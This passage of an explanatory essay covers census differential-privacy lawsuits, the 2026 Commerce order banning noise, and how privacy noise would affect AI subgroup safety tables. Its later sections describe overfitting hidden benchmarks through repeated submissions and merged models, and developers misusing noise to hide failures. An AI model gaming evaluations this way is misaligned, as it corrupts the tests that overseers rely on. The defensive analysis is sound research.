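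### The lawsuits

A 1997 law allows people to sue over "statistical methods" in the census if those methods could change their representation in Congress. In 2021 Alabama challenged the noise before the Bureau had released the redistricting data. According to the University of South Florida College Republicans' *Jurisdictional Statement*, a court filing from August 2026, three federal judges held in June 2021 that the individual voters in the case couldn't sue yet. Without the data, nobody could know whether the noise would weaken their votes, strengthen them or make no difference.

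The next important case began on 15 September 2025, when two Republican groups in Florida sued the government over the 2020 census. Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman running for governor, was also a plaintiff. Loyola Law School's case-tracking page, *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* (2026), lists differential privacy and imputation as the suit's targets. Imputation is the Bureau's use of statistical inference to fill in missing data, in this case for group quarters such as student dormitories.

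On 3 February 2026 three judges dismissed the suit because it was filed too late. The plaintiffs had four years to sue. Even if that period began on 12 August 2021, when the Bureau released the redistricting data, they missed the deadline by about a month. The judges allowed them to file a revised complaint.

The plaintiffs' third amended complaint dropped their challenge to differential privacy, according to the *Intervenors' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Third Amended Complaint* (2026). The intervenors were a retirees' organisation and two students who had joined the case to oppose the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs now challenged every kind of imputation in the 2020 census and no longer claimed that their districts had too many people compared with others in Florida. Noise could have caused a small imbalance of that kind.

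On 7 July 2026 the judges dismissed the revised suit for good, by two votes to one. The majority found no sign that imputation had deprived Florida of a seat. Imputed people made up 3.6% of Florida's count and 3.4% of the country's, so removing them would have hurt Florida more than the average state. The plaintiffs replied that they wanted the Bureau to find the people it had missed, not just remove the imputed ones. The majority also said that it was too late for a court to fix the problem after two elections, and that the suit had again missed the deadline.

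Judge Merryday dissented, warning that the ruling might leave people only a few weeks, or no time at all, to challenge a census. This criticism is fair for imputation, since the Bureau didn't publish its estimate of Florida's undercount until 2022. It is weaker for the noise, because the Bureau had published the main settings and the demonstration files by August 2021. Anyone who objected to them had four years to sue, although under the July ruling a court might have refused to reopen the districts once elections had been held.

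The plaintiffs appealed directly to the Supreme Court (No. 26-205). In October the Trump administration's Department of Justice filed its *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, asking the justices to uphold the dismissal. The docket for *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* (2026) listed the case for the justices' private conference on 13 November. The appeal concerns only imputation, so it can't settle the dispute over noise. Neither the Alabama nor the Florida judges decided whether the Bureau could lawfully add noise.

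### Did the noise change any state's seats?

In October 2025 Senator Jim Banks of Indiana called the 2020 census a fraud in a social media post. He said the Biden administration had used "a shady 'privacy' formula that scrambled the data and miscounted 14 states" and had handed Democrats extra seats. He attached a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that made much the same case.

The noise did not move any House seats between states, because the Bureau added no noise to state population totals. Jarosz, Dick and Caal point out in *Census 2020* that Banks's own letter cites a Bureau memo that makes this clear.

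The figure of 14 states comes from a different source. After each census, the Bureau surveys a sample of homes again to estimate how many people it missed or counted twice. For 2020, it found that it had counted too many people in eight states and too few in six. Those errors arose in the count itself, before the Bureau added any noise. They also didn't follow party lines. Jarosz and colleagues note that the count was too high in both Massachusetts and Utah, and too low in both Illinois and Arkansas.

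Florida has a legitimate grievance about its census count, but less noise would not have increased the state's total. The survey suggests that the census missed about 760,000 Florida residents, or 3.48%, and the University of South Florida College Republicans say the state fell only 171,561 people short of another House seat.

Banks was also wrong to blame the method on Biden. The Associated Press' *GOP effort to add House seats in Florida through census lawsuit* (2026) reports that officials chose the census's statistical methods during Trump's first term. The Bureau set the final privacy-loss budget under Biden, in June 2021, but that decision reduced the noise.

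Noise could have shifted a little power within a state, because legislators draw districts from the noisy counts. Jarosz and colleagues say the noise probably helped rural areas slightly, since the program tended to add people to sparsely populated places. Rural areas are mostly Republican, so this is the opposite of what Banks suggested. The effect was tiny, since the final settings put congressional districts off by a few hundred people at most in Kenny and colleagues' test.

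The Commerce Department banned the noise in June 2026, so its opponents didn't need to win in court. On 1 October boyd, Sarathy, Dwork and Greenwood spoke about the future of the census on a panel at Harvard Law School. *Counted* (Hardy, 2026) introduced the discussion by listing changes that the White House budget office was reviewing for 2030, including a citizenship question, a rollback of the standards for data on race and ethnicity, and a plan to classify noncitizens as nonresidents. Hardy added that proposed changes to privacy protection would have "profound effects" on how much census data the Bureau could share. Data users who had spent years asking for more accurate tables now risked the Bureau publishing fewer tables.

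## What do small groups lose when noise is replaced by coarser or withheld tables?

Department Administrative Order 216-26, which took effect on 4 June 2026, banned noise. This leaves the Census Bureau with two main ways to protect people: publishing less detail or withholding figures. Both mostly remove figures about small places and small groups, the same figures that noise had made least accurate.

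### The order and the reasons for it

The order, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), covers all statistical products from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that calculates gross domestic product. It defines three kinds of protection:

- Noise infusion means modifying a dataset "by adding random values, or noise, to certain entries".
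- Suppression means "expressly redacting certain values".
- Coarsening means reducing the detail of published statistics, for example by rounding, grouping or using ranges.

The agencies must prefer coarsening and may never use noise infusion. They may use suppression only as a last resort, when the law prohibits coarsening or coarsening would largely defeat a product's accuracy or usefulness. Before releasing a product, each agency's director must work with the department's lawyers to review the laws that apply to the product.

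The order doesn't override any law, so Title 13 still applies. George Cook, the Bureau's acting director, said at a statistics conference on 2 August that the Bureau still reads Title 13 as forbidding any publication that would let someone re-identify people, including by reconstructing their records (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026, *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*). The Bureau therefore can't publish the 2020 tables again in 2030 without noise. It has to remove detail until it considers the tables safe.

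The order gives little explanation beyond saying that the department's primary objective is to provide accurate and objective information. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, an NPR report, quotes a department spokesperson as saying that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's statistics. The spokesperson didn't respond when NPR asked for examples. Bureau officials at the conference said that noise changes figures in ways that are hard to explain, and that the White House budget office had repeatedly raised concerns about it. Jarosz and her co-authors, who are critical of the order, say the officials offered anecdotes but no solid research.

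In August, the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* explained how the Bureau would carry out the order. The Bureau counts swapping and synthetic data (artificial records generated from a statistical model) as noise infusion, so it can't return to the method it used in 2010. Products it has already published will stand. It plans to release a demonstration product for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and to make the American Community Survey fully compliant by 2029.

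According to Jarosz and colleagues, the Bureau will still allow random subsampling and probabilistic rounding, in which chance decides whether a number is rounded up or down, because these methods leave the underlying records intact. John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, uses a broader definition than the ban does in a post quoted in the Data Rescue Project's *The Government Just Banned Math (only mildly hyperbolic)*. His definition covers any method that deliberately uses randomness to make a published figure differ from the true one, including these two.

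### Why hiding one number means hiding four

Suppression sounds simple, but totals make it difficult. Suppose a county has three towns and 3,000 residents, and the Bureau withholds every count below 20. (The county and the threshold are invented.)

| Town | White | Black | American Indian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashford | 1,410 | 178 (withheld) | 12 (withheld) | 1,600 |
| Brook | 820 | 64 | 36 | 920 |
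| Carr | 395 | 58 (withheld) | 27 (withheld) | 480 |
| County | 2,625 | 300 | 75 | 3,000 |

Only Ashford's count of 12 American Indian residents falls below the threshold. If the Bureau hid only that number, anyone could recover it by subtracting 1,410 and 178 from 1,600. The Bureau therefore has to hide a second number in the row, such as the count of 178 Black residents. But anyone could recover that count from the Black column by subtracting 64 and 58 from the total of 300, and could recover the 12 from the American Indian column in the same way. To prevent this, the Bureau also hides Carr's counts for the two groups.

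Statisticians call the three extra blanks complementary suppression. In this table they remove the counts of 263 people in order to protect 12.

Even then, readers can work out something about the missing numbers. The American Indian column shows that Ashford and Carr have 39 American Indian residents between them, so Ashford has between 0 and 39. Anyone who knows Carr's figure from another source, such as a tribe's own records, can calculate Ashford's exactly. Other census tables can also reveal the number. If one of them listed Ashford's Black residents by age, a reader could add up the counts for each age group to get 178 and then subtract to get 12, so the Bureau would have to blank out part of that table as well. Quinterno (2026), the census liaison in North Carolina's state budget office, warns of cascading gaps of this kind in *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to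 NC Communities*.

For business statistics, the risk of revealing a firm's data depends on how many firms a figure covers. Goldschlag, in *A new threat to economic data*, gives the example of a county with two breweries. If the Bureau publishes their combined employment, each owner can subtract their own staff and learn how many people the other employs. Goldschlag worked at the Bureau for nearly 17 years and now directs research at the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank.

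### What happens to a group of 12

This table shows what readers would learn about Ashford's 12 American Indian residents under each method. The noise has a standard deviation of 4.5, the same as for a single detailed cell in a 2020 census tract.

| Method | What the Bureau publishes | What readers can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 12 | Exactly 12 |
| Rounding to the nearest 10 | 10 | 5 to 14 |
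| A range | 1 to 19 | 1 to 19 |
| Merging two groups | 190 Black or American Indian residents of Ashford | 0 to 190 |
| Merging the towns | 75 American Indian residents of the county | 0 to 75 |
| Suppression | A blank, and three more blanks elsewhere | 0 to 39 |
| Noise | Usually a number from 3 to 21 | Probably within 9 of the published number |

All the coarsened figures are true. *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance (DAO 216-26)* (2026), an explainer from the Data Foundation, a non-profit that takes no position on the order, calls this a real virtue.

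But a true figure for a large group can still mislead people about a small one. In the merged table, American Indians make up 75 of the county's 3,000 residents, or 2.5%. A health planner who applied that percentage to Ashford would expect 40 American Indian residents, more than three times the real number. Noise of the size in the table would almost never cause an error that large.

Rounding to the nearest 10 does much better, with a typical error of about 3, which is smaller than the noise's, but it gives weak protection. Suppose Ashford had 14 American Indian residents, which the Bureau would publish as 10. If one person moved to the town and the published figure rose to 20, anyone who knew that nobody else had come or gone could conclude that the newcomer was American Indian and that there were now exactly 15. Quinterno also points out that rounded figures often don't add up to their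 totals. Rounding to the nearest 50 would protect people better, but it would reduce the count for the group of 12 to zero.

Probabilistic rounding could preserve more information. The Bureau would have an 80% chance of publishing 12 as 10 and a 20% chance of publishing it as 20. The published value would average 12, with a standard deviation of 4, which is about as much error as the noise in the table. The Bureau doesn't classify this method as noise.

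Small groups also lose the chance to combine their figures. Suppose ten towns each have 12 American Indian residents and a regional clinic wants the total, which is 120. If the Bureau withholds the counts, the clinic has nothing to add up, and if it rounds each count to the nearest 10, they add up to 100. Ten noisy measurements would add up to 120 on average, with a standard deviation of about 14. The Bureau could publish an exact total for those ten towns, but it can't anticipate every combination that someone might need.

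### Fewer tables can still expose people

Rounded and partly blank tables still limit which records could have produced them. An attacker who sees a count rounded to 10 knows that the true count is between 5 and 14, and can enter that range into the same kind of equation-solving software that the Bureau's staff used on the 2010 tables. Unlike differential privacy, coarsening and suppression set no limit on the total privacy loss across releases, so the Bureau has to test each set of tables against the attacks it can think of.

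In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the privacy consultant Desfontaines predicts that future releases will be either useless compared with past ones or "incredibly unsafe".

The prediction is too sweeping for large groups, because totals for states and big cities cover so many people that the Bureau can usually publish them in some detail without exposing anyone. The prediction is more convincing for a group of 12, where almost any exact table is risky and the safe alternatives contain little information.

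### The case for the order

The order's supporters reasonably object to how the Bureau used noise. The 2020 tables had no margins of error and included some impossible figures. According to Brookings' *What's the noise?* (2026), supporters see the older methods as more transparent and easier to understand. A town council that sees a blank at least knows it has no figure, and most people understand rounding.

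They can also argue that elected governments should decide how much accuracy to give up for privacy. The Data Foundation considers this a legitimate policy choice, and notes that the American Statistical Association itself called the size of the privacy-loss budget "both a policy and social question." For the 2020 census, a committee of Bureau officials made that choice.

Goldschlag agrees that the data should be more precise and says that statistical agencies often choose to release too little. In 2022 the Bureau planned to round wages and more than double the population threshold for suppressing data in the public files of its monthly jobs survey. It dropped the plans after users objected.

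However, the order bans a family of methods from every product, whether or not they caused trouble there, without setting a standard for accuracy or an acceptable level of risk. For decades, the Bureau has used a simpler kind of noise in its County Business Patterns tables, multiplying each firm's employment by a random number that raises or lowers it slightly. The errors mostly cancel in large totals. According to Goldschlag, this method gives a useful total for brewery employment in a county with 20 breweries, but under the ban the Bureau might publish only a statewide total.

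If the department mainly wanted accuracy, it could have required exact population totals for every town, as the National Academies had recommended for 2030, and let statisticians choose how to protect the detailed tables. At least three speakers at the August conference accepted that the department could put accuracy first, but said the agencies' experts should choose the method.

The way officials carried out the order also weakened the case for clearer explanations. They published it without asking for comments, and according to the Data Rescue Project, several pages that mentioned differential privacy or noise infusion then disappeared from the Bureau's website. The Bureau can no longer combine noise with coarsening and suppression, but an AI evaluator could still do so when publishing results.

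### Who expects to lose data

Five associations of population researchers and data users responded in PAA's *Statement on Commerce's Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026). They expect "less privacy for our personal information, or less usable data, or both", and want the department to rescind the order. If it doesn't, they want it to publish a plan and invite comments before changing any product. Brookings reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren also questioned whether the department had enough evidence and had consulted enough experts.

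The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) says that even some critics of the 2020 noise have deep concerns about the order. They wanted better local figures, and the ban may leave them with fewer.

Many places are at high risk of losing detailed data. In North Carolina, Quinterno reports, 21% of counties have fewer than 20,000 residents and 59% of towns and cities have no more than 2,500. Without detailed data, officials there may be unable to calculate local cancer rates or map empty homes. APDU counts 33 counties in Kansas with fewer than 4,000 people. It also warns that the Bureau may merge single years of age into bands of five or ten years, which would make it hard for school districts to predict how many children will start school each year.

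Redistricting may change even more. Abowd told NPR that coarsening was "guaranteed to reduce the level of detail drastically", and that most mapmakers would probably find the resulting data unusable. Abowd led the adoption of the system that the order abolished, but Bureau officials gave a similar warning. They said the last redistricting file without noise, from 1980, had less detail on race, no counts of voting-age residents and block data for only some areas. States drew districts after that census, so "unusable" may be too strong for mapmaking in general. The loss would be more serious in voting-rights cases, where plaintiffs need to know how many voting-age residents of each race live in a proposed district.

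Officials have been inconsistent about how much will disappear. In July the Commerce Department said the order would not discontinue any statistical products, according to the Data Foundation. In August, Bureau officials confirmed that they would stop publishing some entire data sets, according to attendees' notes from the conference reported in Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026). Both statements could be true if a product continues with fewer tables, but that would not help a group whose table was dropped. One official acknowledged that small groups were the hardest to protect and that disclosure avoidance had hurt them most.

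The Bureau will still hold the detailed records, which approved researchers can use in secure data centres. These researchers can publish results protected with noise, because the order covers only the Bureau's official products. A university may have the staff and money for this work, but a rural county with a few hundred residents is unlikely to.

### What has changed since August

The order has already delayed results from the American Community Survey, which asks a sample of households about subjects such as income, health insurance and language. On 4 August the Bureau postponed the survey's 2025 one-year estimates, normally published in September, without giving a new date. A month later, The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to urge a solution. The signatories included the American Statistical Association, the National Association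 of Counties and the National Association of Home Builders.

The estimates came out on 29 October, according to CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), and were the survey's first release under the order. They are a poor test of what happens to small places because the main one-year tables cover only areas with at least 65,000 people, and a supplementary set covers only those with at least 20,000, according to a Census Bureau bulletin (2026).

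The five-year estimates cover places of every size, so they will be a better test. They usually come out in December, but on 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working towards a release in January 2027. They will still show only part of the effect, because they pool answers from 2021 to 2025 and only the 2025 data will have the new protection. The first five-year file prepared entirely under the order will cover 2025 to 2029 and, on the usual timetable, would appear in December 2030. Until then, a small town comparing successive releases may have trouble telling a real change from a change of method.

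In the 2030 census, small racial and ethnic groups could lose their counts as well as detail. Jarosz and colleagues report that leaked planning documents cite the order as a reason to leave race and ethnicity off the main census form. CTData (2026) lists the removal of those questions among the proposed federal changes that were open for comment until 2 November. If the government adopts that proposal, the census will not collect the answers needed to count Ashford's 12 American Indian residents or the 75 in the county. A new administration could revoke the order before the 2030 count, but the Bureau has to redesign its tables now, and its staff had planned the census assuming they could use noise.

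## Whose privacy, if anyone's, would a subgroup safety result expose?

Every census table describes real people, but a safety table may contain only a system's answers to prompts that the developer's staff made up, in which case there is nobody's privacy to protect. The case for noise is strongest when the figures come from large numbers of real users. Evaluators also have a reason to add noise that is unrelated to privacy, because it can stop developers from tuning a system to a hidden test.

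| Data behind the result | Protected unit | What a small cell could reveal | Does differential privacy suit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented prompts | None | Nothing about any person | No |
| Tests with volunteers | The volunteer | A disability or illness, and how the system failed that person | Yes for large studies; consent may work better for small ones |
| Real conversations | The user | What someone asked about | Yes, if it covers the user's whole history |
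| Incident reports | Everyone involved | Who suffered harm, or who reported it | Only for totals over many incidents |
| Work of paid testers and raters | The worker | Opinions, background or quality of work | Rarely |

### Invented prompts and willing volunteers

Suppose an evaluator writes 500 prompts in the voice of a deafblind person, and the assistant gives dangerous answers to 88 of them. The data contain no deafblind person's record, so adding or removing one person's record can't change the count. Publishing the exact count therefore satisfies differential privacy with ε equal to zero, and noise would only make it less accurate. This no longer holds if the evaluator copies prompts from users' messages, even with the names removed.

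Public data about real people is a less clear case. The Gender Shades study used portraits from the websites of six national parliaments, according to Barocas and colleagues. A small cell could reveal that a program had misclassified a politician's gender, but anyone could learn that by running the program on the same photo. The more serious problem is consent. The photographer usually chooses a picture's licence and the person in it has no say, which adding noise to the results wouldn't change.

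A study with volunteers can expose people even when the group isn't tiny. If an assistant gave harmful answers about self-harm to all 30 volunteers with a certain illness, anyone who knew that a friend was one of the 30 would learn that the friend had discussed self-harm with it. Differential privacy suits a study with thousands of volunteers. With only 40, the evaluator can instead ask each one for permission to publish exact figures. This gives them a choice, though some may feel pressure to agree or may not foresee what the results will show.

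Some volunteers agree to much more, such as the paid actors who consented to appear in videos that Facebook AI released and who stated their own age and gender. Adding noise to totals from their videos would be pointless, since anyone can count them. Near and Darais warn that differential privacy in one release does nothing to reduce the risk from other releases based on the same data, so adding noise to a table would not protect people whose transcripts a developer publishes alongside it.

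### One conversation or fifty

Differential privacy is best suited to real conversations, because a live service has very many of them and asking every user for consent is difficult. The developer still has to choose what to protect. Suppose that over a year it finds 55 harmful responses about self-harm to deafblind users, 50 of them to one user and one each to five others. The developer could publish a count in any of the following ways, all with ε = 1.

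| Protected unit | What the developer counts | Count before noise | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | Every harmful response | 55 | 1.4 |
| One user | Up to 50 harmful responses per user | 55 | 71 |
| One user | Up to 5 harmful responses per user | 10 | 7 |
| One user | Users with at least one harmful response | 6 | 1.4 |

In the first row, the published figure would probably fall between 52 and 58. A relative who knew that the other users had few such conversations could conclude that this user had dozens. The guarantee hides whether the user had 49 or 50 conversations, but the privacy loss for the user's whole history can reach ε = 50, which provides no protection.

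The second row protects the user but adds so much noise that the count is useless. The last row counts people instead of conversations, which protects the user with no more noise than the first row. Readers learn how many people the assistant failed, but not that it failed one of them 50 times.

A monthly cap on each user's contributions isn't enough either. Near and Darais point out that such a cap protects what someone does in one month but not what they do every month. It therefore wouldn't protect a user who regularly talks to an assistant about self-harm.

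Differential privacy applied to each user can give weaker protection to people whom users mention. If two parents separately ask an assistant about their child's illness, the child appears in two users' histories, and the child's privacy loss can be twice the stated ε.

### When one person makes up the whole cell

Suppose a database of AI incidents contains a single case in which an assistant encouraged a teenager to self-harm. Differential privacy hides whether any one person is in the data, so here it would hide whether the incident happened. A regulator needs to know whether there has been one such case or none, so noise would defeat the purpose of the database.

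The publisher could instead leave out the teenager's age and town, ask the family for permission, or give the full report only to investigators. If newspapers have already covered the case, there may be little privacy left to protect. Noise is more useful for totals over thousands of reports, but the publisher would have to decide whose privacy to protect. A report can expose the employee or doctor who filed it as well as the person harmed, and several people may report the same incident.

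Paid testers and raters pose a similar problem, because a few people often produce a large share of the data. Suppose 12 people rate 500 responses each, and one of the 12 is deafblind. A row for "deafblind raters" would then show one person's opinions, and perhaps how strict or careless that person is. To protect the rater, the evaluator must add enough noise to hide all 500 ratings. At ε = 1, the noise in a count would have a standard deviation of about 707, more than the number of ratings in the row. The evaluator would do better to recruit more deafblind raters, get this one's consent or leave the row out.

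### True facts about a whole group

A result can harm people without exposing anyone's record. Suppose a developer reports that 4% of conversations with users from one country involve attempted fraud, compared with 2% for everyone else. If the 4% comes from 100,000 conversations, with at most ten from each user, noise at ε = 1 would typically change the count of 4,000 by about 14, and the percentage would still round to 4%. Banks or employers might then become suspicious of everyone from that country, including people who have never used the assistant. Differential privacy is designed to allow inferences like this, which don't depend on any one person's data.

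Barocas and colleagues point out that people may not want anyone to evaluate how a system treats their group, even if the evaluation might uncover problems. A dataset that records who belongs to the group can itself be harmful, and guessing membership from appearance can be stigmatising. They also ask who gets to decide whether an evaluation goes ahead, a question that can't be settled by adding noise.

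Evaluators can reduce the stigma by reporting what the system did instead of what users asked for. A high rate of attempted fraud can make the users look bad, but a high rate of dangerous medical advice to deafblind people is a fault in the product. Withholding every unflattering figure would also hurt the group, because its members can't demand a fix for a problem they don't know about.

### Keeping a hidden test useful

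Many evaluators keep their test items secret so that developers can't train systems on them. But a developer can fit a system to a hidden test using only the scores. It could submit hundreds of slightly different versions, keep the ones that score above average and combine them. The combination would do well on those items, partly by luck, and worse on new ones.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed that this can happen without any intent to cheat. The researchers generated 20,000 records with 10,000 random attributes each and gave every record a random label, so no program could predict the labels with better than 50% accuracy. They used half the records for training and the other half as a test set. A simulated analyst used both halves to find attributes that seemed to correlate with the label, then built a classifier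 from the 500 most promising ones. The classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on the test set.

Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, treats each test item as the protected unit. For each model that the analyst submits, it does the following:

1. It calculates the model's average score on the training set, which the analyst can already see, and on the hidden set.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, to which it has added a little random noise, it returns the training score.
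3. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden score with Laplace noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 0.04. A model that scores 0.72 in training and 0.70 on the hidden set would usually get the answer 0.72, so the analyst learns only that the two scores are close. A model that scores 0.80 in training and 0.71 on the hidden set would get a number near 0.71, and the analyst would know that the training score was too high.

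The total privacy loss is at most

ε = 2B / (σn)

where B is the budget, σ is the scale of the noise in the returned score and n is the number of hidden items. With a budget of 10, noise of scale 0.01 and 10,000 items, ε is 0.2. A model can do unusually well on a hidden set by luck only if its design reflects something about those particular items, and a small ε limits how much the analyst can learn about them. When Dwork and colleagues repeated their experiment with a version of Thresholdout, the false 63% disappeared.

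Noise has a different effect here than it had in the census. It makes some individual answers slightly less accurate, but it keeps later scores trustworthy.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a simpler method for public competitions, with no random noise. Their leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. An entrant therefore can't learn from small, lucky improvements. Opening several accounts weakens this protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds.

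Both methods were designed for a single score, while a subgroup safety table has many. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, found that this makes a hidden test much easier to overfit. They asked how many items an evaluator needs to measure the best of k submitted models accurately when users can weight the criteria as they like. With a fixed number of criteria, the requirement grows with the logarithm of k. If the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of that logarithm, the requirement grows with the square root of k. For a million submissions, the logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000. (These are rates of growth, not numbers of items.)

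They also simulated attacks on four language-model benchmarks. Each attack combined two models in thousands of ways, randomly choosing which one answered each question, and then merged the most successful combinations by majority vote. On average, the merged system falsely came first in 95% of trials when the attacker could see scores for separate tasks, and in 49% when the attacker could see only overall scores that set a new record. It never came first on questions kept out of the attack.

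The attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. The attacks are still a good reason not to send developers a full table of hidden-test failures by hazard and subgroup after every update. An evaluator could report only clear improvements, with noise added, which is roughly how the paper's algorithm works. But if the margin for a "clear" improvement is too large, the evaluator will also hide real progress. An evaluator who tests a finished system once and then retires the items doesn't need these precautions.

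Noise in the scores also can't keep the items secret. In the competitions that Blum and Hardt studied, entrants could see the test questions, and the organisers hid only the answers. A safety evaluator has to send its prompts to the system, and a developer that runs the system on its own computers can record them.

### What noise can't protect

Nobody could learn how to make a nerve agent from a count of failures, with or without noise. The dangerous material is in the prompts and answers, so the evaluator has to withhold or edit those. The failure rate could help an attacker choose a system, if one assistant answers 30% of requests about weapons and another answers 1%. Ordinary amounts of noise wouldn't hide that difference. If the developer needs time to fix the fault, the evaluator can delay publication.

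Differential privacy isn't suited to protecting trade secrets either, because it hides the contribution of one record among many, while a developer's training method or safety filter affects every result in the table.

The same is true of a developer's reputation. The table exists to report a system's failure rate, and differential privacy aims to preserve such facts. In the hypothetical study of 10,000 volunteers, noise at ε = 1 would typically change the count of 137 cases of dangerous medical advice by one or two, which would not make the result any less embarrassing for the developer.

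### Privacy as an excuse

For small groups, however, even noise added in good faith can hide a bad result. A developer could cite its users' privacy to justify adding so much noise that readers couldn't tell a 5% failure rate from a 20% one.

Companies have used privacy in this way before. In *Privacy Pretexts*, Van Loo (2022) describes financial firms under investigation that withheld files from the US consumer finance regulator, saying they had to protect customers' data. Amazon, Meta and Alphabet have also cited privacy when keeping information from competitors. Van Loo accepts that such claims usually contain some truth, which helps make them effective. In *Framing Privacy*, van Zeeland (2025) similarly argues that dominant technology companies define privacy to suit their own interests.

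Developers have similar motives when it comes to safety tables, which these works don't cover. Barocas and colleagues report that development teams often disclose nothing about their own disaggregated evaluations, and may fear helping competitors. By contrast, when the news organisation ProPublica evaluated COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, it published its data and code, and many researchers used them to re-examine its conclusions. Outsiders can't check a result so thoroughly with only a noisy table.

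Still, an excuse based on differential privacy is easier to test than a refusal to publish, because the developer has to state the protected unit, the sensitivity and ε. If the results come from invented prompts, the excuse is false. If one volunteer can change a count by only 1 and ε is 0.1, readers can ask why the developer chose such strict protection.

They can't tell from the table whether the developer drew the noise fairly. Suppose the true count is 7 and the noise has a scale of 1. A developer that secretly drew ten random numbers and used the lowest would typically publish a count of about 5. With a scale of 10, it would usually publish a negative number, which most readers would take to mean no failures. An outside auditor could prevent this by drawing the noise or by comparing the table with the exact counts. Van Loo argues more broadly that regulators and others need to see personal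 data to act for individuals, which supports giving an auditor such access.

Public records of how companies use noise would also help. NIST's *Now Available for Comment! A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* invited comments until 14 November 2025 on a plan for a public database of systems that use differential privacy. If developers listed their safety tables there, readers could compare the noise in one company's results with the noise others needed for similar data.

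## How much would noise blur results for a rare subgroup or a rare hazard?

A failure rate for a small group is uncertain even without privacy noise, because a different 40 users would have had a different number of failures. How much the privacy noise matters depends on how large it is compared with this sampling error. At ε = 1, the two are about equal when an evaluator expects two failures, and the noise soon becomes unimportant as the expected number rises. At ε = 0.1, the noise is the larger error until there are about 200 expected failures.

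### Where noise overtakes sampling error

Suppose n users each have one conversation with an assistant, and each conversation fails with probability p. The expected number of failures is np, and the variance of the count is np(1 − p). Laplace noise adds a variance of 2/ε² when each user can change the count by at most 1. The two errors are independent, so their variances add up:

variance of the published count = np(1 − p) + 2/ε²

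When failures are rare, 1 − p is close to 1 and the sampling variance is close to np. Noise is then the larger error if

np < 2/ε²

The threshold is a number of failures, regardless of group size. Noise distorts a count of two failures by the same proportion whether the group has 40 users or 40,000, so a rare hazard in a large population is as hard to report as a common one in a small group. The table shows the total error, including noise, as a multiple of the sampling error alone.

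| Expected failures | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 10 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.4 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 |

Shoham and Ligett (2026), in *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Relative Risk and Odds Ratio*, split the uncertainty in the same way for comparisons between two groups. They conclude that noise does the most harm to results that were already unreliable. In one example, a trial, 189 of 11,034 people on a placebo had heart attacks, compared with 104 of 11,037 on aspirin. The relative risk, the aspirin group's rate divided by the placebo group's, was 0.55. Noise at ε = 1 made its 95% confidence interval only 3% wider.

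A tuberculosis trial from 1948 had much smaller counts. Four of the 55 patients on the drug streptomycin died, compared with 14 of 52 in the control group. Shoham and Ligett compared the odds of survival in the two groups. Without noise, the estimated odds ratio was 4.7, with a confidence interval 14 wide. The average width rose to 44 at ε = 2 and to about 1,100 at ε = 1. Random noise can push the count of four deaths close to zero, and dividing by a number near zero gives a very large result.

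Their conclusion holds for the values of ε they tested, from 0.5 to 2, but fails at ε = 0.1. A count of 50 failures has a typical sampling error of 14%, which is good enough for many purposes. Noise at ε = 0.1 would raise the total error to 32%.

### Three cases at ε = 1

In a group of 40 users with a failure rate of 5%, the evaluator expects two failures. Sampling error is about 3.4 percentage points and noise is about 3.5, for a combined error of 4.9. The noise makes the estimate much less precise, but readers could not have learned much from the exact count either, because two failures among 40 users are compatible with any true rate from below 1% to about 17%.

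With 10,000 users and the same failure rate, sampling error is 0.22 points and noise is 0.014 points, so the noise makes almost no difference. The evaluator could choose much stronger privacy, such as ε = 0.1, and the total error would still be only 0.26 points.

In the third case, an evaluator compares two versions of an assistant on separate groups of equal size and finds six failures with the old version and two with the new one. The sampling variance of the difference is about 6 + 2 = 8, so the gap of four is 1.4 standard deviations. Noise adds a variance of 2 to each count, which brings the total to 12 and reduces the gap to 1.2 standard deviations. Statisticians usually want about two before they call a difference real, so the evaluator can't say that the new version is safer, with or without noise. If the failure rates stayed the same, reaching that threshold would take 1.9 times as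 many users without noise and 2.3 times as many with it.

### Ten breakdowns instead of one

All three cases assume that the evaluator uses all of ε = 1 on one set of non-overlapping groups. Suppose it splits that budget equally among ten overlapping breakdowns, by age, language, disability and so on. If the privacy losses simply add up, each breakdown gets ε = 0.1, and the threshold rises from two failures to 200. At a failure rate of 2%, a group would need about 10,000 users to produce 200 failures, as many people as took part in the whole hypothetical study of volunteers.

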